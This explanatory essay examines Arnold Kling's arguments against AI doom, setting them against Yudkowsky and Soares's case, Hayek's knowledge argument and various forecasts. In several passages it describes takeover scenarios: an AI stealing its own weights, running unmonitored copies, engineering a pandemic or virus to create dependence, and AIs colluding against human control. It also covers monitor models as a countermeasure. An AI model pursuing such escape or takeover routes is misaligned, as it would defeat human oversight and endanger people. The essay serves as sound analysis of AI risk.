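# Arnold Kling's arguments against AI doom

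## What is the doom argument, and what did Kling think of AI before ChatGPT?

Arnold Kling, born in 1954, is an American economist with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Cato Institute's *Arnold Kling* page, he worked at the Federal Reserve Board from 1980 to 1986 and at the mortgage company Freddie Mac until 1994, when he started Homefair.com, one of the first commercial sites on the web. He co-edited the economics blog EconLog and now writes the newsletter In My Tribe.

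Kling criticizes the doom argument, which holds that superintelligent AI would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity if anyone built it. In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, and Soares is its president.

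### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky and Soares first claim that someone will build a superintelligence, though they put no date on it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Jakub Kraus (2025) lists their reasons for expecting it. Some company executives openly plan to build such a machine and stand to profit from it, AI that automates AI research could speed up the work, and no law of physics prevents silicon from matching the brain. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares adds that the heads of AI labs talk of AI systems that outperform human researchers within one to four years. He and Yudkowsky hope this is wrong but do not know that it is.

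The book includes a story about a takeover, meaning that one or more AIs gain control that humans cannot reverse. When the story opens, an AI named Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Yet its developers do no real safety testing, which Kraus finds implausible.

The next claim is that the machine's goals would differ from ours. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is an AI that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. To make one, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and let a fairly simple procedure adjust them over trillions of words. They don't write the model's behavior line by line, and nobody can tell what it will do by looking at the finished numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say such systems are "grown, not crafted." They also expect training to produce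 something like wanting, in the thin sense that a chess engine wants to win when it protects its queen and lays traps. But training a system to succeed doesn't determine what it will pursue in unfamiliar surroundings, much as evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream.

Kraus thinks the comparison with evolution proves less than the book's argument requires. AI companies have engineers who pause training to check progress or add clever test cases, while natural selection had none. That seems a fair complaint, although tests show only how a system behaves while engineers are testing it.

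The next claim is that a superintelligence with goals of its own could defeat us. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, an AI can copy itself in minutes, and it might find weapons in areas of science that people have not yet reached. In their story, Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that define the model), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that replicate themselves. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. Each stage of the story is also an obstacle that people could make harder to overcome, for example with tighter security at AI companies and laboratories, or with cheap models that watch more capable ones for signs of malice. By then there might also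 be billions of other capable AI agents, and they might resist a takeover by one of them. The book's online supplement replies that if nobody knows how to steer one such system, nobody knows how to keep the others on our side, and they might collude.

The last claim is that we could not correct the mistake in time. Engineers normally learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure with AI would leave no chance to learn. They compare the problem to a space probe, whose defects often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. They argue that an AI weak enough to test safely differs from one strong enough to kill everyone, and that methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. Kraus finds that they never explain why the two should differ so sharply. If ability rises gradually, each generation of AI could help engineers make the next one safe.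 Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this too, since in their view an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust.

Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Kling disputed the doom argument's first claim, that engineers would manage to build a machine with human-like intelligence. His later objections are mainly to the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and to the confidence with which people forecast that it will.

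### Why he thought AI would be so hard

Kling's clearest short statement of his earlier view is a post on Econlib (2009). The economist Tyler Cowen had written that machines would never outcompete humans across the board. Kling agreed that believers in the singularity were "far too optimistic about artificial intelligence." The singularity is the moment when smarter-than-human intelligence arrives and change becomes too fast to foresee.

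He gave a brief reason and apologized for being glib. Most human intelligence, he wrote, is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't spell out. He thought it consisted of elaborate metaphors that people first acquire through their senses, and he saw AI researchers as trying to design the same thing from the top down. He called this a variation on the "fatal conceit," the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase for the belief that planners can design a social order that grew out of what millions of people separately know. Kling expected computers and robots to matter economically without changing everything. He thought the large change would come from bioengineering.

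Readers of Econlib objected at once. One pointed out that programmers can also make computers learn from the bottom up, from experience, and that one machine can pass what it has learned to another without loss. Another, Michael Vassar, wrote that every AI researcher he had met knew about tacit knowledge, and that he could think of none whose work fit the description "top-down design". The readers have turned out to be right on this point, because the language models that Yudkowsky and Soares describe are products of learning, and their makers did not design what is in them. Kling may still have been right that much of human skill resists being written down as rules, but he was wrong to suppose that engineers would have to write it down.

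### The baseball objection

A year earlier, Kling had made a more specific argument against one proposed route to human-like AI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had written about the economics of a singularity for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The world economy was then doubling about every fifteen years. Hanson calculated that if a new transition followed the pattern of the shifts to farming and to industry, the economy might come to double in a week to a month. He believed the route to such growth was brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer so that the copy behaves as the brain did.

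The growth figures did not shock Kling (2008). When a reader asked what monthly doubling could mean, he answered that it meant twice as much real stuff every month. He granted that this would take ridiculously fast productivity gains by present standards, but said that gains over the previous fifty years had been ridiculously fast by the standards of 1500. But he rejected the emulator, "because the brain depends on all of the physical experiences of the body."

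Kling proposed a test in which someone unplugs his brain and plugs in the emulator. If it really emulates his brain, it should be able to direct his body to catch a baseball. But Kling learned to catch over years in that particular body, with its reach and reflexes, and the emulator had none of that experience. He did not see how it could make the catch. He wrote that he had put this to Hanson in person and that Hanson was not convinced.

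Two commenters on the post gave good replies. TGGP answered that the patterns in the emulator did live in Kling's body, because they are copies of patterns in his brain, which was in his body for every catch and every dropped ball. An atom-by-atom copy of his body, assembled elsewhere, would have the same motor skills. Christopher Rasch added that if the emulator sent the same impulses down the spinal cord as the brain does, there would be no reason for the body to respond differently.

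William Newman raised a different objection, though he was not very hopeful about emulation himself. He noted that the word covers two projects, copying one person's wiring in detail and building a machine on the general principles of the brain. He thought Kling had set the wrong test for the second project, because an artificial brain need not operate a stranger's body immediately to count as intelligent. Newman would be very impressed by one that could learn to do so within a year or two.

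Together, these replies answer most of the objection as a claim about what is possible. If the emulator is an exact copy, it carries what the brain learned. If it is a new brain built on the same principles, it can learn for itself, as every child does. Kling could still say that a copy of the brain alone leaves out something the rest of the body contributes. In a 2009 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, he was still objecting to scientists who treat the brain as "disembodied." Including the body's contribution would make the copying harder, perhaps much harder, because the scan would have to cover more than neurons, but that doesn't show it is impossible. A more modest version of his point is stronger. It says that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world, and that a mind without that experience would need time to get it.

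### Hoping that Kurzweil was right

None of this made Kling hostile to the future the believers described. He had been reading the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil since 2000, when he discussed one of Kurzweil's books in an essay, *Autoregressive Models*. In September 2005 he quoted on Econlib (2005) what he took to be Kurzweil's general answer to his objection. Kurzweil said engineers would get the software for AI by reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, models existed of a couple of dozen brain regions, and by the mid-2020s there would be effective models of all of them. The mid-2020s have come without a working model of the whole human brain, so Kling had good reason to doubt that forecast, although capable AI arrived without such a model.

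The following month, in *Kurzweilomics*, a column for the website TCS Daily, Kling (2005) worked out what Kurzweil's ideas would mean for the economy. Kurzweil held that the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade. Kling inferred that the growth rate of productivity, or output per worker, should double every decade too. He started from growth of 3.5 percent a year in the decade ending in 2005, which gave 7 percent a year for the next decade and 14 percent for the one after that. At those rates, productivity in 2025 would be more than seven times its 2005 level, and an average income of $35,000 would grow to more than $250,000 after adjusting for inflation. The trustees of Social Security, the American public pension system, were assuming productivity growth of 1.6 percent a year, which would have raised $35,000 to about $48,000 over the same twenty years.

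Kling wrote that on Kurzweil's path, the problems economists worried about for mid-century would shrink to almost nothing, including U.S. foreign debt, the cost of pensions and Medicare, and even the gloomier scenarios for global warming. The country would pay off its debts the way a lottery winner pays off a car loan. "I hope that the lottery-winning Kurzweil scenario materializes," he wrote, though he was still uneasy about how fast the government was piling up promises to future retirees. He judged recent productivity figures to be reasonably consistent with the optimistic case, but American productivity growth came nowhere near 7 percent a year over the next decade, or 14 percent over the decade after that.

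The column does not mention danger from AI. Kling treated very fast growth as a windfall, and his only doubt about AI was whether it would work. He said his next essay would sketch a different future, "based on my skepticism about artificial intelligence." In that essay, *The Age of Radical Enhancement*, which the blog Isegoria quotes at length, he expected change to come from enhanced people instead. He suggested that within twenty years, everyone on the tenure track at the top mathematics departments might depend on drugs, genetic modification or direct links between brain and computer.

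### Two different doubts

Doubting that anyone can build a superintelligence is different from doubting that a superintelligence would kill us, and a person can hold either view without the other. Someone who shares Kling's 2008 view that engineers will never reproduce a human mind can still accept the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because the title is only about what happens if anyone builds a superintelligence. And someone who expects a superintelligence within two years may still think that people would keep control of it.

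In the posts and columns of 2005 to 2009, Kling doubted that AI would work, so he had little need for a view on whether it would be dangerous. Once AI began to do what he had expected it not to do, he needed separate reasons to think humanity would survive it. His earlier points about tacit knowledge and the body could supply those reasons only if he adapted them to show that a machine could outthink every human and still lack the knowledge it needed to overpower them.

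## Why does Kling doubt that a highly intelligent AI could take over?

Since ChatGPT appeared, Kling has given two reasons to doubt that intelligence can solve every other problem. In his newsletter, he argued that mastery of the digital world doesn't bring mastery of the physical world or of human society. In a magazine article on central planning, he drew on Hayek to argue that much of the knowledge an economy needs never reaches any central mind. People who think a superintelligence could defeat humanity tend to believe that a machine that thinks well enough can work out for itself how to earn money, win allies or build a weapon. Kling does not discuss takeover in either piece, so readers have to work out for themselves how much protection his points offer against one.

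### Three realms

In *Beyond Language Models*, Kling divides the world into digital, physical and social realms, and ranks them by complexity. He grants that language models can master the digital realm. He considers the physical realm more complex because particles can combine in so many ways and evolution has worked on the results for so long. He ranks the social realm as the most complex because culture evolves so fast. He warns that although these ideas seem clear to him, he may only have sketched them.

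Kling thinks AI is held back by problems that are physical or social rather than digital. He describes today's models as masters of the digital realm, but sees curing cancer as a physical problem that may also have social causes, and transforming education as a social one. He reads a newsletter about the Alpha School, whose author stresses that pupils need strategies to motivate them as well as AI learning tools.

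Kling thinks cybersecurity is a social problem, even though it looks like a digital one. He wants easy access to his bank account, and criminals want to impersonate him to get into it. Anything that makes access easier for him also makes it easier for them. He quotes the economist Thomas Sowell on social problems: "There are no solutions, only trade-offs." He spends much more time proving who he is than he did twenty years ago, and his accounts are still vulnerable.

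Kling also thinks philosophers since René Descartes have neglected the social realm by picturing a thinker alone in a room. "We decide what to believe by deciding who to believe," he writes. If he is right, a machine that reasons better than anyone might still fail to persuade people who don't trust it.

Kling therefore doubts that "genuine artificial intelligence is close at hand." This is a claim about timing, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could accept it and still fear what happens then. The bank example may also count against Kling on takeover. An intruder only has to find a place where people chose convenience over safety, which it can do without solving the trade-off between them, and by Kling's account there will always be such places.

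### How AI has done in each realm

Kling was right to concede the digital realm. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI has since become much better at mathematics.

Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable a brilliant mathematician too. But Sable had goals that its makers never intended, and it stole its own weights. Skill at mathematics is no evidence that an AI would have such goals or steal its weights. Mathematics also suits a machine unusually well. A mathematician needs no facts about the outside world, and a program called a proof checker can report every error with very little computation. An AI can therefore practice by failing thousands of times without harm, which isn't possible for anyone trying to seize a government.

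Waymo's driverless cars have the best record in the physical world. In its own studies, the company has found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Kling was writing about language models, which are a different kind of system, but a superintelligence might be able to use both.

Waymo's former rival Cruise did worse. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road as it pulled over. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise paused its driverless operations nationwide. The accident fits Kling's view that the physical world is hard for machines, because pulling over is usually safe after a crash and the car did not detect that this case was different. It also shows that a state can quickly take a fleet of machines off the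 road when their operator complies, though it doesn't show what would happen if a machine hid its plans or resisted.

Kling's three realms may also misplace the boundary between what AI does well and what it does less well. AI tends to do best on tasks where a reliable test, such as a proof checker, can catch its mistakes, and worse where catching them requires good judgement. A lot of desk work with text and data depends on such judgement, although Kling would presumably place it in the digital realm.

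Seizing power would also require judgement, so an AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it would carry out a plan to do so. But poor judgement in today's models is only weak evidence against a takeover, since the doom argument is about far more capable machines.

### Knowledge that no planner can collect

Kling's other reason for doubt comes from an old dispute in economics about central planning. In *Wicked Problems Remain*, a Reason magazine article titled *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work* online, Kling (2024) responded to people who hope that AI will finally make central planning work. A wicked problem has many interacting causes, and nobody can test all the plausible remedies. People often can't even agree on what the problem is. Kling's examples include climate change, drug abuse, international relations and the organization of an economy.

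According to Kling, people who hope computers can plan the economy reason that chatbots have absorbed an enormous amount of data, that large amounts of data produce knowledge, and that this knowledge will enable computers to plan. Kling first denies that chatbots absorb any knowledge. He thinks they find patterns in how people use words without knowing what the words mean. When he asked ChatGPT to summarize his views on the 2008 financial crisis, it included explanations that other economists favor and he does not.

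Another of his examples in the article, though, suggests that ChatGPT has learned much of what words mean, or something that works nearly as well. After a few hours of refining prompts, Kling could get it to grade essays on how well they address differing points of view, a task for which he would have needed months to write a program. But his main argument doesn't depend on whether chatbots understand what they read. He says that even if they had absorbed everything in their texts, they would lack knowledge that an economy needs.

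Kling follows Hayek's 1945 paper *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Some of the knowledge an AI would lack is tacit, the kind Kling had stressed in 2009, and nobody will ever put it in a form that a computer can take in. People may not know how they would trade one good against another until they face actual prices. Other knowledge is dispersed among many people, each of whom has only a small part of it. A shopkeeper knows what sold this morning, and a mechanic knows which machine is about to fail.

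Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. Kling adds that the cost of a good is whatever people must give up to get it, so nobody can know that cost until people trade. Planners who abolish the market therefore lose the figures they need.

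Kling argues that even a computer with all present knowledge could not replace competition, which Hayek called a discovery procedure, because some knowledge doesn't exist yet. When Kling wrote, Apple had just introduced its Vision Pro headset, and nobody knew what people would use it for or whether it would succeed. A firm that guesses wrong loses money and has to adapt. Without prices, profits and losses, a planner's computer would not even detect its mistakes. Kling does think economists could use AI to fill their simulations with thousands of varied artificial characters and compare how different policies turn out, but he expects this improvement to be incremental.

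Economists and legal scholars disagree about how much of Hayek's case still holds. Acemoglu (2023), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that even if Hayek was right to favor decentralization, AI "may have fundamentally changed the nature of the game." According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, optimists think AI might do this by processing more information than markets do, capturing the knowledge in human judgement, or simulating competition. The institute replies that the optimists conflate different kinds of knowledge and treat every unsolved problem as an engineering detail.

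One of Kling's examples partly supports the optimists. He describes two ways to automate lending. Programmers can write down the rules that an experienced loan officer follows, or a computer can study a large sample of past loans and find what distinguishes the borrowers who repaid. The second method doesn't require anyone to put the rules into words. A machine can pick up some tacit knowledge from the records that skilled people leave, much as it can learn chess from old games. But this doesn't work for skills that leave no record, or for choices that nobody has made yet.

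Others besides Kling have pointed to this large gap. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School argues that planners who use AI will still be unable to collect enough data for accurate predictions. Thinking Machines, a company that develops AI, wrote that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" by the people who acquired it through their work, and that anyone who tries to gather it for a "centralized intelligence" will meet the same difficulty as the planners. DBx (2026), the economist Donald Boudreaux writing on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes this statement from a *Wall Street Journal* report and comments that AI can replace markets no better than an abacus can. That comparison goes too far, because AI, unlike an abacus, can learn from a bank's loan records.

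### What a takeover would require

A defender of Kling could extend the argument to takeover. An AI that killed nearly everyone would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips. The knowledge of how to supply them is spread among millions of engineers, miners and truck drivers, who would be dead. The AI could not have read all of it, because much of it was never written down. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working, at least for a while.

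This is a real obstacle, but only for an AI that needs the economy to keep going. Wrecking an economy takes much less knowledge than running one. A saboteur who cuts a power line doesn't need to know what customers would have paid for electricity. An AI that was careless about its own survival, or wrong about what it needed, could do terrible damage and then fail as a ruler.

Bad planners can also hold on to power for a long time. Kling writes that the Soviet Union fell in part because its planned economy could not keep up with the West. By then, though, the Communist Party had ruled for about seventy years. The Soviet Union also had richer rivals, while a machine that had defeated all of humanity would have none.

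An AI might not need central planning to gain power. A factory that buys a steel bolt benefits from what miners and metalworkers know without having to learn it. An AI with money, whether earned or stolen, could likewise benefit from other people's knowledge by buying laboratory equipment and hiring staff. Hayek's argument is against a planner who does without prices, and an AI could keep using prices until it had its own robots and factories. The best reply in Kling's defense is that the switch from human workers to machines would still be slow, because the robots would have to learn in practice what the workers had learned, and people might notice what was happening.

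The AI could also work through people, and Kling has described some of the means. In the Reason article, he writes that chatbots can impersonate celebrities, therapists and romantic partners, and that they connect with people emotionally far better than any earlier program. He also expected people to be able to direct robots in ordinary language within a few years. These observations fit poorly with the idea that language models are confined to the digital realm. If people decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe, a chatbot that millions trust already has some influence in the social realm, whether or not it understands society.

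Companies may give AI the access it would need to take over. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that businesses could adopt AI faster than they adopted computers. Computers spread slowly because a company needed technicians, security experts and special software to use them. An AI that could do all of those jobs could start installing itself the day after the company signed a contract, and could also plan the staff's training. Alexander thinks this consideration dominates once AI reaches superintelligence, though he calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer delay. He is writing about ordinary business, but a hostile AI could use the same access.

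Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* raises a doubt similar to Kling's. It suggests that elections and battles are too complex for anyone, however clever, to understand and control perfectly, and it calls chess a poor model for them. This is probably right, and it counts against stories in which an AI foresees every move. But no human conqueror has had perfect control either. An AI would need only enough of an advantage over its opponents, and the complexity of society hampers them too.

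Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such doubts partly with a story. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* retells it, an AI releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. The AI knows that people will then turn to it for cures, and it gains power because they need its help. It doesn't have to understand their whole society to predict this. But it does have to design the virus, a hard problem in Kling's physical realm that it might not be able to solve by thought alone.

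The general claim is that an AI would not need this particular scenario, because the smartest entity around would have many options that no human had imagined. If an AI had twenty independent routes to power, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. But the routes are not independent if they all require the same missing knowledge, such as how to keep a chip factory running without its staff. A failed attempt would also put people on their guard and make the next one harder.

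Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an AI could get the knowledge it lacks before anyone stopped it. Kling's points about tacit and dispersed knowledge are good reasons to expect this to take time and a lot of real-world practice. They don't show it is impossible, and a patient AI that people found useful might have plenty of time.

### One AI or many

Kling doesn't ask in either piece whether power would end up with one AI or with many, but other writers have used arguments like his against the idea of a single ruler. Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) supposes, for the sake of argument, that a modern computer could run a small economy of the year 1800. It argues that the computer still could not perfectly organize a modern economy, because firms and individuals now use AIs to make their own decisions, and the planner would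 have to account for those AIs too. Advances that improved the planner could therefore also make the economy harder to plan.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong." If AI follows the pattern of earlier major transitions in evolution, they expect intelligence to grow in a plural and social way and stay closely tied to humans. This agrees with Kling's view that thinking is social, but an analogy with evolution is weak support for such a confident forecast.

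A world of many AIs would make it harder for one of them to seize everything, as Kraus also argued. But Yudkowsky and Soares replied to Kraus that the others might collude, and that applies here too. Thousands of copies of one model may share the same goals, so having many of them doesn't by itself prevent a takeover. Even AIs that compete with one another could together take over the work and decisions that now give people their power.

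## Why does Kling distrust confident forecasts of doom?

Someone can think an AI takeover is possible and still doubt that anyone knows how likely it is. Kling had reasons for this kind of doubt long before chatbots. His August 2000 essay *Autoregressive Models* is about Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecast that computers' share of all intelligence on Earth would rise from less than 1 percent to more than 99 percent within a century. Kling asked how much faith such a forecast deserves, but not whether the computers would be dangerous.

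### Extending a trend

An autoregressive forecast extends a quantity's past pattern without modelling what causes it. Kling gave an example of his own, in which he predicted that Yahoo's page views would level off at 1.5 to 2 billion a day. He based this on the company's quarterly reports of page views, using their growth rate and how that rate was changing. He ignored how quickly people in different countries were getting online and what new services Yahoo was launching. Such a forecast works only while those causes keep interacting as they did before. A structural forecast starts from the causes, and economists like it to include prices and how buyers and sellers respond.

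Kurzweil relied heavily on Moore's Law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the area of a transistor halves every 12 to 24 months. This roughly halves the cost of computing power every two years. Kurzweil expected the cost to keep falling at that rate even after transistors could shrink no further, and he listed technologies that might replace them. Kling objected that Kurzweil gave no reason to expect the new technologies to improve as fast as transistors had.

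The forecast reminded Kling of graduate school during the energy crisis, when "systems theorists" had used a complex nonlinear model to predict that the world would deplete its natural resources and suffer an economic catastrophe. His description fits *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of the economists' main objections was that such models left out prices. When oil becomes scarce, its price rises, so drivers burn less of it and drillers look for more. But the economists could not prove the model wrong and had no precise forecast of their own to offer instead. They were uneasy about any precise long-term forecast of a nonlinear process. Kling guessed that Kurzweil's forecast was "not much more reliable" than the doomsday scenario. The book's scenario put the collapse within a hundred years, not by 2000, so it was too early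 to call it a failure.

Kling's illustrative figures show how much such a forecast depends on its assumptions. Suppose machines had 0.000001 percent of all intelligence in 1960 and 0.002 percent in 2000. Their share grew 2,000-fold in forty years, which is about eleven doublings, or one every 3.65 years. A share can't pass 100 percent, so it makes more sense to extend the ratio of machine to human intelligence. That ratio was about 0.00002 in 2000, and it would be 99 if machines had 99 percent. Growing from 0.00002 to 99 takes log₂(99 ÷ 0.00002), or about 22.2 doublings. If each takes 3.65 years, machines would reach 99 percent around 2081.

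If each doubling takes twice as long after 2000, the date moves to about 2162. In Kling's own illustration, machines reach 99 percent of the world's intelligence in 2099, which implies a doubling about every four and a half years. The date also depends on the starting figure, which Kling chose only for illustration, since nobody can measure what share a 1960 computer had. If that share was a tenth of what he supposed, past growth was faster and the date is about 2062, while a share ten times larger gives about 2116.

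Machines reach 99 percent in all of these cases. An error in the growth rate only changes when they overtake people. Yudkowsky and Soares put no date on superintelligence, so such errors barely weaken their argument. To deny that machines would ever overtake people, Kling needed a reason for the growth to stop.

### Why Kling expected growth to slow

Kling looked for that reason on the demand side. The computer industry had a joke that whenever Andy Grove of Intel found a way to make computers faster, Bill Gates of Microsoft found a way to use up the extra speed. Kling took the joke as a small model of supply and demand. Once Gates could no longer sell people bloated software that needed faster machines, Grove would earn too little from the next generation of chips, and computing power would stop following Moore's Law. "We may be close to that point now," Kling wrote, "if we have not already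 reached it."

He was wrong. Intel's Pentium 4, which went on sale in November 2000, had 42 million transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced in March 2024, joins two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. Counting only one of those pieces, the number of transistors has doubled about every two years. Part of the increase comes from larger pieces of silicon, but growth clearly did not end in 2000.

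Kling did hedge, allowing that computing on the internet might be growing even faster than Moore's Law and presenting his sense of a limit, which he called "adoption drag or cultural friction," as a feeling and a guess. Still, his mistake shows a weakness of structural forecasts. He was right that growth in computing power needed growing demand, but he didn't foresee who the new buyers would be. Video games and later AI gave people reasons to want far more computing power than office software needed. In this case, simply extending the trend would have produced a better forecast than thinking about its causes.

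### Is the doom argument a forecast of this kind?

Kling's criticism of Kurzweil applies only partly to the doom argument. No AI has ever taken over, so people who expect a takeover can't extrapolate from past cases. They argue from causes, such as how engineers train AI and what a cleverer opponent could do. They depend on trends mostly when they predict how soon superintelligence will arrive. The argument that humanity will survive AI because it has survived every new technology so far relies much more on past patterns. Kling warned against relying on such patterns in a time of structural change, and the arrival of machines cleverer than people would be such a time.

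His complaint about missing prices is more useful against the doom argument. People respond to danger as they respond to scarcity. If AI systems began to cause serious harm, companies would probably spend more on security, insurers would charge more and governments would step in. A forecast of doom that leaves out these responses has the same defect as the resource models of the 1970s. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that rising oil prices give people years of warning, while the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond. The strength of Kling's point depends on how much warning people would get.

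### Hanson, experts and bets

In October 2009, Hanson argued that economists should listen more to technologists about which technologies will be feasible and at what cost, and that technologists should listen more to economists about what those costs will do to society. He complained that each group preferred its own folk version of the other's subject. Kling quoted the passage on Econlib (2009) and took it to mean that he should stop claiming that AI would be very difficult.

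Kling replied that he tried not to argue from authority, even in economics, where he cited a theory to explain why it was convincing. He had formed his views on AI by reading books about it, including *On Intelligence* by the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, and he had found "a pattern of errors" in Kurzweil's predictions. Some engineers said that of course people would someday reverse-engineer the human brain. Kling pointed out that nothing could refute this, because somebody could still be saying it after a thousand years without success. If engineers set milestones and bet money on meeting them, he would probably bet against the engineers.

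In the comments, Hanson asked whether Kling deferred on any subject to people who had studied it more. Kling said he often did, but not to AI experts, because they seemed ignorant too. He did not claim to know more than they did, but he had less confidence in their knowledge than they had, and he wanted his own position to be "robust if they turn out to be wrong."

Another commenter, Zac Gochenour, asked how much weight Kling would give to someone who had read a few books on economics and then contradicted him. That is a fair question, but TomB made a distinction that helps Kling. Experts deserve deference only on conclusions that rest on their expertise, and a forecast also rests on forecasting skill. An engineer can know a great deal about how a program works and still be a poor judge of when a better one will arrive.

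Hanson's division of labor between technologists and economists supports Kling's case better now than it did in 2009. The doom argument includes a technological claim, that someone will build a superintelligence, and a claim about what would then happen to society. By Hanson's rule, Kling should defer to technologists on the first, but economists deserve a hearing on the second. Hanson himself became a critic of doom. His 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which Panickssery (2023) excerpted, attributes part of the fear of AI to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and part to fear of change.

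Kling was right to demand milestones, but a bet tests only the milestone that the bettors choose. If engineers had bet him that they would reverse-engineer the brain by 2025, he would have won but learned little about AI from it, because engineers built capable AI by training programs on text instead.

Doom is even harder to bet on, because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened. The skeptic can get around this by paying first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had written for EconLog alongside Kling, gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. It is hard to infer either man's p(doom), his stated probability of such a catastrophe, from these terms. Doubling money in thirteen years is a return of only about 5.5 percent a year, which a borrower might accept without expecting the world to end.

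Tyler Cowen recently challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that such people mostly give him optimistic investment advice. For example, they told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which paid off well for him. These people expect AI to transform the economy and think this brings some chance of extinction. For most investors the transformation matters more, so a worried person and an enthusiast will buy the same shares. Those purchases test predictions about how fast AI will improve, but not about whether it will kill people.

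### Kling's own long-range forecasts

Kling has not always met the standard he set for the engineers. In March 2009, seven months before Kling asked for milestones, a reader on Econlib (2009) asked whether he still believed his earlier projections of economic growth. He replied that very high growth later in the century was still highly probable. He may be right, but nobody can check that forecast for decades.

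In another forecast, from 2005, Kling imagined top mathematicians depending on artificially enhanced brains within twenty years, but by 2025 AI was changing mathematics instead. His objection to "disembodied" intelligence has also been a poor guide to what AI could do, since language models learned to write and program without bodies.

In the more recent *Beyond Language Models*, Kling doubts that genuine AI is close at hand. This is hard to check because he doesn't say what would count as genuine or how soon "close at hand" is, so he could repeat the statement however capable the machines became. A reader named Marcus had predicted something like this in November 2009, in a comment on Kling's reply to Hanson. Marcus wrote that when a machine could really learn, some people would deny it and nobody would be able to prove them wrong.

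These mistakes support Kling's general view that long-range forecasts are unreliable, but they also count against his own forecasts. He underestimated both computing power and AI, which is a reason to discount his doubts about how capable AI will become. It is much weaker evidence about whether capable AI would be hostile.

### What follows from not knowing

Some people who fear AI doom now give probabilities and dates. Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent, and Soares at above 95 percent. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes lower estimates with deadlines. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10 percent. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, sees perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year AI will stop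 people from living normally, which includes death, enslavement and the collateral damage of a major war. The AI Futures Project expects that sometime in 2027 an AI will be able to match the researchers at an AI lab.

The last of these is the kind of milestone Kling asked for, and people will soon know whether it was right. Shlegeris's estimate is harder to test. If a skeptic put the chance at 1 percent, a quiet year would have a probability of 80 percent on Shlegeris's view and 99 percent on the skeptic's. A quiet year should therefore move an observer only slightly toward the skeptic's view.

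Kling gives no p(doom) in *Beyond Language Models* or in his Reason article on central planning, so readers can't tell from either piece whether he would put the chance at one in a thousand or one in ten. The omission fits his distrust of precise forecasts but makes his view harder to compare with Hubinger's.

The main reply to this distrust is that not knowing how dangerous something is doesn't make it safe. Scott Alexander called the step from uncertainty to safety the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in 2023, replying to Cowen's argument that AI's long-run effects are radically uncertain and that people should press ahead. Failing to identify a mushroom, for example, doesn't show that it is safe to eat. Uncertainty should make confident optimists more worried and Yudkowsky less sure of doom. *Wizards and prophets of AI* gives Alexander's own estimate of the chance of doom as 33 percent.

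Someone who gives Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent estimate of the risk a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise believes the risk is 1 percent, should put the overall risk at about 11 percent (0.1 × 99.5 + 0.9 × 1). Even if they otherwise saw no risk at all, they would have to be about 99 percent sure that Yudkowsky is wrong to get the overall risk below 1 percent.

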